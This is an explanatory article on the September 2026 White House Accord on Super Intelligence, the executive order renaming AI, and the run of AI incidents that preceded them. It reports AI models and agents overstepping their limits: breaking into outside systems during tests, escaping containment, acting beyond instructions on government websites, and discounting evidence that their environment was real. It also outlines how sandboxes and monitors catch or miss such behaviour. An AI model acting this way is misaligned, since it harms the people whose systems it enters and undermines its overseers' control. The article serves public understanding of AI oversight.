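# The Trump administration's "AI guardrails" of September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence

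## What the White House announced on 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) that President Donald Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord sets out four kinds of checks for companies that build the most advanced AI, from controls run by a company's own staff to oversight by a committee of its board of directors, but it creates no legal duties. Critics and some news outlets later called these checks "AI guardrails", though Trump had rejected calls for guardrails earlier on the day he signed the accord.

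Trump also signed an executive order that day, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which makes "super intelligence", or SI, the government's name for AI. The accord and the order are separate documents, as Compton (2026) reported that evening in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. However, Stanciuc (2026) presented the accord's two pages as if they came from the order in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

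A model is the trained program underlying a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Companies increasingly use these models to build AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or using websites. An agent with internet access can do harm that a program limited to answering questions cannot, and one clause of the accord concerns models that enter computer systems without authorization.

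### The lunch and the signatures

Trump hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Over the preceding months AI models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and some in the industry had called for a slowdown. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the purpose as addressing Americans' fears about the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson also took part. Trump posted the seating chart online, which showed Nvidia's Jensen Huang on his right and Elon Musk on his left.

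Afterwards Trump held an impromptu press conference outside the West Wing and said that he and a large group of AI leaders had signed an accord. Fewer people signed it than attended the meal. The signatories besides Trump were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google; Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI; Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia; and Elon Musk, founder of xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX.

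OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is missing from that list. He gave the keynote at the company's developer conference the same day (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Nvidia is a slightly odd fit because its main business is selling the chips on which other companies train their models, whereas the accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models. Nvidia also builds some models of its own, but it is less clear how much of the accord applies to it than to the other five.

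Trump published the accord late that evening on Truth Social, his social media site. It has one page of text and a second page of signatures. Basu calls it a one-page pact, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it a two-page accord. Trump's signature is captioned "President of the Unites States", a misspelling that Parks (2026) pointed out the next day in *Trump administration misspells United States in AI memorandum*. The document has a second title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

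The people involved described the accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start". Rugaber and colleagues report that he also said the technology has "very real risks" and that the mechanism for dealing with them was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president in a post on X with getting the companies to take responsibility for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks saw the job as done. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Zuckerberg said that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and that people needed to be able to trust the technology to work as intended. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, JD Vance, spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies over regulating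 them.

Trump announced some measures only in speech, and none of them are among the accord's four steps. He told reporters that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and that within days, after consulting the industry, he would name someone to oversee the agreement. He also said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs, in order to win over communities that oppose new data centres.

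Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported on 4 October that the Director of National Intelligence would lead a new group that included Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. This could be the committee Trump had in mind at the press conference, but its connection to the accord is uncertain. A group of senior officials with general responsibility for AI would also differ from a body that monitors six companies' promises.

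### The four steps

The signatories begin from a principle: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Responsibility therefore rests with each developer separately, and the rest of the page describes what a responsible developer should have in place. The signatories call it "four layers of controls and audits". The fullest quotations from the text are in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). According to the document, each company should:

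1. "implement robust internal controls" to keep track of what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release, in areas such as "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to stop the models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways";
2. "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" and that someone fixes whatever problems come up;
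3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who makes a separate assessment of whether those controls work;
4. give an "independent committee of the board of directors" the task of overseeing all this, receiving reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and seeing that the company fixes the problems they find.

In AI research, a model is "aligned" to the extent that it pursues what its developers intend. A model that breaks into someone's server to finish a task is misaligned, even if nobody told it to do harm.

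One group of staff runs the controls, another group checks that they work, an outside auditor checks again, and all three report to the board of directors. None of the four steps includes a report to the government or the public, so anyone outside the company who wanted to know whether it had done what it agreed to would depend on what the company or its auditor chose to publish.

The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should" adopt the four layers. This is weaker than Free Press Journal's report that the document "mandates" the layers and that companies "must" adopt them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026), Connor Martin argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. Martin used to negotiate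 binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

That reading fits the verbs, but according to Mascellino, the signatories also commit to the measures whether or not a law follows. The accord therefore contains both a statement of what the signatories believe companies in general should do and a commitment to do it themselves. Anyone trying to hold Google or xAI to the accord would rely on the commitment. As far as published accounts of the text show, neither passage sets a deadline for a company to have its auditor or board committee in place.

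Martin finds the word "will" only once, near the end, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" for safety. This promise may have more practical effect than it seems to, because American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. AI companies that jointly decided to hold back their models could violate it. In a September essay, Amodei had asked the government to waive those restrictions so that the companies could cooperate on safety. Martin thinks one could plausibly read Trump's signature under the promise as a signal that federal enforcers would not act against such cooperation. He also says it is unclear whether Trump meant this. Such a signal would reassure a company's lawyers much less than a written waiver would.

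The accord closes with the statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," which would legally require what companies now do by choice. The sentence gives no date, no condition that would trigger a law, and no one responsible for writing one. This wording helps explain how Amodei and Sacks could both welcome the accord, since someone who wants binding rules can treat the four steps as a first draft of them, while someone who doesn't can point to the word "may".

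Little in the four steps was new. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had promised to. Martin compares the accord with the more detailed voluntary commitments that Joe Biden's administration obtained in 2023.

### "Guardrails" and "self-policing"

In debates about AI, guardrails are any rules or checks meant to keep the technology from causing harm. The word can refer to a law, a company policy or a filter inside a chatbot, so it is convenient in headlines but does little to show who has to do what. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) announced "tighter guardrails on cards" in its headline, apparently as good news. The writer Karl Bode also used the word on 30 September, when he called the accord worthless.

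A few hours before the lunch, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI chatbot that helps people navigate government services, and promised that the government would not limit AI development or back calls for guardrails and other restrictions. Rugaber and colleagues quote him as saying he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He described AI development as a race between the United States and China with a winner, a loser and no second place.

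When Trump signed the accord, he was consistent with what he had said that morning. He had ruled out restriction by the government, and the accord is a set of checks that companies apply to themselves, which he called self-policing. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, adding that the companies understood they had to do it. Self-policing here means that companies set and check their own safety rules, with no regulator able to compel them. A company that hires an outside auditor is still policing itself if it picks the auditor, agrees on what the auditor may see and decides what to do with the findings.

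Basu says the result makes industry self-regulation Washington's official answer to the recent run of AI safety failures. Trump compared the document to "a constitution", but that overstates its force, since courts can enforce a constitution against the people it binds. Academics quoted by the Associated Press that day were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw an intention to balance regulation against the freedom that innovation needs, while Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

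### The order that renamed AI

Trump signed the executive order a few hours after the lunch. A week earlier he had pitched the new name at the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on Truth Social, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The stated reason, Stanciuc reports, is that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. That name dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

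Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the president's plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Since September 2026, the phrase has meant AI in general in White House documents, while in research papers and companies' warnings about the future it usually means a system that does not exist yet. The accord's title uses the White House's meaning, and its four steps concern frontier models that companies are training and selling now.

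Executive Order 14434 mostly concerns the wording of government documents. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, federal departments and agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of the old name in their letters, public statements, web pages, reports, policy papers and anything else that is not statutory. The requirement applies to the "maximum extent permitted by law", so agencies must still use the old term where a statute requires it.

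The change applies only to future documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and other documents keep their wording unless Congress or an agency separately amends them. A president cannot, in any case, rewrite an act of Congress by executive order.

The order defines "super intelligence" using Congress's existing definition of artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That section defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A January 2025 executive order on AI policy, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, used the same section to define "artificial intelligence", so the two terms cover the same things. On a plain reading, spam filters and programs that recommend films now count as super intelligence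 in federal correspondence.

The order instructs federal agencies and the president's science adviser, but places no safety duty on any company. A developer could ignore the new name and skip all four of the accord's steps without violating the order.

Its practical effects so far are on vocabulary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards for AI, posted a notice that it "is working to update its communications" to include the new term, and Wiley Rein expects the term to appear in guidance, reports and invitations to bid for government contracts. State laws, international standards and companies' own policies still say "AI". Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, sees the real task for organisations as handling two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but may not in others. A company selling software to the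 government might find "SI" in the invitation to bid and "AI" in the statute behind it, and would have to check that both terms cover its product.

The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, 60 days to submit proposed legislation. According to Dickey, the proposal must cover a federal definition of "super intelligence", possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes, and any further executive action that might be appropriate. Basu adds that Trump called on Congress to write the new terminology into law. Doing so with the present definition would change only the wording, but a new definition could also change the reach of the laws that depend on it. Wiley Rein names several that could be affected, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the legal basis for federal work on AI standards.

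The firm bases its view of what Kratsios might propose on a speech he gave to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. He stressed economic growth and scientific discovery, argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation, and pointed to American work on testing models and coordinating cybersecurity. The speech suggests the administration's priorities, but it is weak evidence of how a legal definition would be worded.

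The 60 days ran out on 28 November 2026. No proposed definition appears to have become public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted a draft by the deadline that the White House has not released. Until Congress changes the statute, "super intelligence" in federal documents will keep the meaning "artificial intelligence" had before.

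## The AI incidents and warnings that preceded the meeting

In the ten weeks before the signing, four of the six companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into outsiders' computer systems. The head of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models four days before the lunch. Trump dismissed the alarm for most of September, but midterm elections were five weeks away, and many voters were uneasy about AI and its data centres. The accord let him respond without restricting the companies. That probably explains its timing better than any single incident does.

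### What the companies disclosed

The worst of the incidents involved Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, which reported a security breach in mid-July. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach while the company was testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Such tests are supposed to stay isolated from the internet, but this one did not, according to Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the incident compromised accounts on four services and prompted a Senate investigation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" to the world, according to Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026).

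About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its Claude models had also entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The review found no attempt at concealment.

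Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The other two signatories, xAI and Nvidia, do not appear in these disclosures, which could mean that their models did nothing similar or that the companies had not looked as hard.

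OpenAI's later disclosures concerned government websites. In June, one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but according to TechSpot, the authorities did not learn of it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also acted in unexpected ways on American government sites. They had collected information from two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and data from the Census Bureau, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). All of it was public, and OpenAI found no sign that the agents had entered SEC accounts or changed SEC data, but the agents had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in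 *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents reposted SEC information elsewhere online, and that OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies.

Transluce, an independent AI research lab that had also been investigating, said the same day that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but it could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude on government systems, as DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents accessed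 Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*.

These incidents differ a lot in severity. NPR reports that most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by then was routine research in which agents read public pages. An agent that reposts a public filing does far less harm than one that breaks into a company. Altman said on 25 September that the Hugging Face breach was "still the most severe event we've seen". However, the public knew only part of what had happened in September. OpenAI learned of some of the activity on government websites from Transluce. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

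### The calls to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of the word. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

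Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He believed private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

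Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly. He personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate drew attention because he was in charge of the alignment work and was staying in the job.

Four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had started helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He believed this had drastically sped up progress since around that summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

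Amodei was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that equally misaligned agents with greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing quickly while alignment stays roughly the same. The second assumption is easier to doubt, since companies were adding safeguards after each incident.

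When people proposed pausing AI in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He argued that current models offer plenty to study, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

"Pacing" in his plan does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

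1. Each frontier company gives "embedded evaluators" ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need the government's support.
3. Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

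Altman replied the same day that he agreed and would match Anthropic's commitment, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). He wrote that weekend that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments. Later in the month, Jensen Huang said that labs unable to control their systems should shut down.

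Anthropic and OpenAI's most concrete promise was access for evaluators. This would help outsiders check whether a company was being careful, but it would not by itself slow a training run.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Amodei had presented this as a strength of the plan, since coordination would let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Even if he was sincere, someone other than the leading company needs to decide how fast is too fast.

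### OpenAI's pause and how long it lasted

OpenAI announced on 25 September, hours after its disclosure about government websites, that it had paused training of its most capable models. The pause also covered evaluations and any use of these models with tools. TechSpot links it to a separate incident on 20 September, in which an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. (Reuters dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake.) OpenAI said that it would start a new training run rather than continue with the model involved, and that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

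OpenAI had paused training before. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety. TechSpot describes this as a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and says that OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. Condon dates the first halt to July, and may be referring to the evaluations that OpenAI suspended after the Hugging Face breach.

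On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, which made the company look cautious on the eve of the White House lunch. The next day, however, as Lau and colleagues note, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

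Neither form of restraint lasted long. According to KSL, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, six days after it announced the pause and two days after Greg Brockman signed the accord on its behalf. OpenAI described the restart in a blog post on 23 October. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November, at most about two months after OpenAI withheld the previous flagship. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra among the top two models in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

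This does not show that OpenAI broke its word. It had promised to resume once it had more safeguards, and it did tighten its security controls and bar internet access during frontier training. If GPT-6.2 Astra did behave better, holding back a model with safety problems and releasing Astra instead would fit Amodei's idea of pacing fairly well. But the pause lasted only six days, while Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough.

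By November, Amodei wanted more than voluntary steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that month, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

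### The antitrust suit

About a week after the companies pledged to slow down, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI. They alleged that the companies had violated antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. The general theory in such cases is that competitors who agree to hold back a product harm its buyers, much as they would by agreeing on a price.

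Proving an agreement is probably the plaintiffs' hardest problem, because companies that merely copy each other's public decisions do not usually break antitrust law. Amodei described his first step as unilateral and said the second would need government support. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on the same day looks more like coordination, but he made it in public, and Google and xAI had made no matching commitments.

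The suit was still a proposed class action when Lau and colleagues described it on 1 October, so no judge had yet allowed the four subscribers to sue on behalf of others. No ruling seems to have become public by early December. While the suit remains open, the companies have a practical reason to want the antitrust waiver that Amodei had asked for.

### Trump's response and the coming elections

In his first reaction to the essay, on 13 September, Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation without giving specifics, blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", and said he did not want to give up America's edge over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

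A day later he had dropped the concession. He wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. To show that he could restrain a company when necessary, he said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and that one of the company's more advanced models had faced a temporary ban. Trump was therefore objecting to standing rules, which would apply whoever was president, rather than to government power over AI companies as such.

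The post also included a warning to "Traitors, and Leakers", which Walker (2026), in *Trump Claims the Only AI "Guardrail" Needed Is Himself*, took to be aimed at anyone who backed regulation. In the same month, Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". In a post on 19 September announcing an "AI Force", he blamed Democrats for the growing concern about data centres and AI risk, and promised not to hinder the industry's growth.

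His point about China is a serious objection to a slowdown by American companies alone, and Amodei's third step is meant to address it. Trump moved slightly in that direction when he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in the week before the accord. Condon reports that Trump agreed to share information on AI dangers and to coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

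Trump also had economic reasons to resist, which he summed up as "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Building data centres and other AI infrastructure had accounted for a large share of growth in his second term, and stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September as investors considered what a slower buildout would mean.

The Associated Press described AI as a political liability ahead of the midterm elections on 3 November, with many voters opposed to more data centres and worried that AI would eliminate jobs and harm children's education. Walker also cites concerns about the environmental effects of data centres and the use of AI in surveillance cameras. Rahm Emanuel, a former Democratic congressman and White House chief of staff, compared the country to a car on a dark, wet road with its headlights off, and accused Trump of falling asleep.

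Polls from a year earlier show that much of this unease predated the summer's incidents. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey published the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Neither question measured how many people would change their vote over AI, which mattered most to the White House in September. But the Gallup result suggests that Trump's position on guardrails was unpopular. Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, so an agreement with the companies was one of the few things he could offer worried voters before the election.

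## The promise of internal controls and oversight teams

In the first two of the accord's four steps, some of a company's own staff run controls on its models and others check that the controls work. All six signatories had already published broadly similar policies. The accord mainly added a promise about models that break into other people's systems, and each company decides how much of its work that promise covers. News reports about OpenAI from the same autumn raise doubts about how much internal checkers can do when management is in a hurry.

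### The wording of the two clauses

Under the first step, a company should monitor its models "during training and deployment around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" (quoted in Free Press Journal) and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".

The two halves of this clause set very different standards. On biological and chemical threats, a company only has to monitor. If it found that a new model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, the clause wouldn't require it to add safeguards or hold the model back. On hacking, the companies promised a result, and it's doubtful that any of them can guarantee it. Mascellino connects this part to disclosures in the preceding months that several signatories' models had broken into outside systems.

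The signatories left several terms undefined. They set no threshold for a "frontier" model, so each company can decide which of its models count. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The phrase "training and deployment" is also ambiguous. Most of the summer's break-ins happened during evaluations, which come between the two, and some of OpenAI's later incidents involved research models that the public never had access to. A sensible reading would include both cases, but a company could argue for excluding them.

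The phrase "areas like" implies that the three risks are only examples. It also does not specify how serious a risk has to be. "Cybersecurity" could mean that a model helps a beginner write a virus, or that it finds unknown flaws in a power company's software and exploits them without help. The examples omit nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as AI that helps build better AI, a capability that was one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting a slowdown.

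"Unintended" could refer to the developer's intention or the customer's. If a customer tells an agent to break into a competitor's server, the customer intends the break-in but the developer presumably doesn't. The clause probably refers to the developer's intention, but then what counts as unintended depends on what the developer has written down.

The second step asks each company to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls "are operating as intended" and that any problems get fixed. Accountants who audit the internal controls of American public companies check both whether a control is well designed and whether it works as designed. Read literally, the second step covers only whether the control works as designed, so a team could truthfully report that a weak control was operating as intended.

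The most important word in the second step, "empower", is also the vaguest. It could mean giving the team a budget and access to the logs, or giving it the right to stop a release over the chief executive's objection. The signatories also set no deadline for the controls or the team. The closest they come is a general statement that companies should resolve issues promptly.

### How such controls work

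To find out how well a new model can hack, a company's engineers usually run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with dummy targets. They give the model no internet connection and no passwords that work anywhere else. If the model can't get out of the sandbox, nothing it does during the test can hurt anyone.

Setup mistakes are a common way for this to fail, as when Anthropic accidentally left its test environment connected to the internet. The kind of team described in the second step could catch such an error by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before each test. The check takes minutes, but someone has to be assigned to do it, and the test has to wait until they finish.

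The next safeguard is monitoring. Software records each command the model issues, and often a second AI model reads the record and flags anything suspicious for a person to review. The company can hold each risky action until someone approves it, which is safer but slows the work, or it can review the record afterwards, when a break-in may already be over. Either method works only if the monitor covers the run. OpenAI learned from an outside lab about some of what its agents had done on government websites, which suggests that its own monitoring had missed it or that nobody had followed up.

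An engineer who sees something odd also needs to know whom to tell, ideally someone who doesn't work for the manager whose deadline is at stake. Reports made this way should also reach outsiders whose systems the model has touched. In the case of the Australian Medicare portal, about three months passed before the authorities heard about it.

Finally, someone needs the authority to stop a test or a release, because otherwise an internal team can only advise. This is probably the most burdensome control for a company, which can lose customers and fall behind competitors during a delay. It is also the one that the accord's first two steps leave out.

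### What the companies had already promised

By the end of 2025, all six companies had published some form of safety framework. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them, and describes what the company will do when a model crosses one. Many of these frameworks followed from a pledge AI companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 version of the policy also made one executive responsible for carrying it out and let staff report violations anonymously. Anthropic's written policy therefore already included most of the first two steps.

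OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership makes the decision. The group has no power to stop a release, and the second step would not require OpenAI to change this arrangement.

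The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers more risks than the accord, including models that manipulate people and models that might resist human control. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, is narrower, covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It commits Meta to stop developing a model whose risk is critical and cannot be reduced. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, is unusual in giving numerical criteria, though they are not always demanding. One is that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of honesty.

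The clause on hacking is the most substantial addition to what these documents already covered. The frameworks mostly concern people who misuse a model, such as a criminal who asks for help with malware. Some also discuss models that act against their developers' wishes, but none of the companies had flatly promised that its models would not break into computer systems. It also matters a little that rivals signed the same text, since outsiders can now ask all of them the same questions.

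In another respect, the accord's first two steps commit companies to less than most of their existing frameworks do. Those frameworks specify what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous, but the first step doesn't.

### What the steps mean for Nvidia

Nvidia was among eight companies that joined the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in September 2023. Those commitments covered safety testing before release, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Nvidia later published its own framework, which rates a model's risk by its abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts.

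The accord's first step concerns only a company's models. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. Nvidia can monitor these models during training, but it can do little monitoring during deployment because they then run on other people's computers. Meta has the same problem with the models it has released this way.

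Nvidia could also decide that none of its models is at the frontier, in which case the first two steps would not apply to it. It influences AI safety mainly through its choice of customers and the security features it builds into its chips, which neither clause mentions. Signing was probably less of a burden for Nvidia than for the other five companies.

### Wheeler's objection

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) makes the main criticism of the first two steps, that AI companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, from 2013 to 2017. He had already argued, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, that "power does not regulate itself" and that democratic institutions should write the rules for AI. His publisher,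 the Brookings Institution, is a think tank that takes donations from Google and Meta, so his criticism does not favor its donors.

The undefined terms could lead to the problem Wheeler raised. A company could count only its flagship product as a frontier model, exclude research models from "deployment", and tell its internal team to check a short list of controls. It could then report that everything was operating as intended while its riskiest experiments ran with little supervision.

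Companies have used this kind of freedom before. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Both companies gave reasons, which may have been good, but no outsider had to agree to either change.

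The signatories also wrote that each company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Controls that only the company can see are unlikely to change many of those people's minds.

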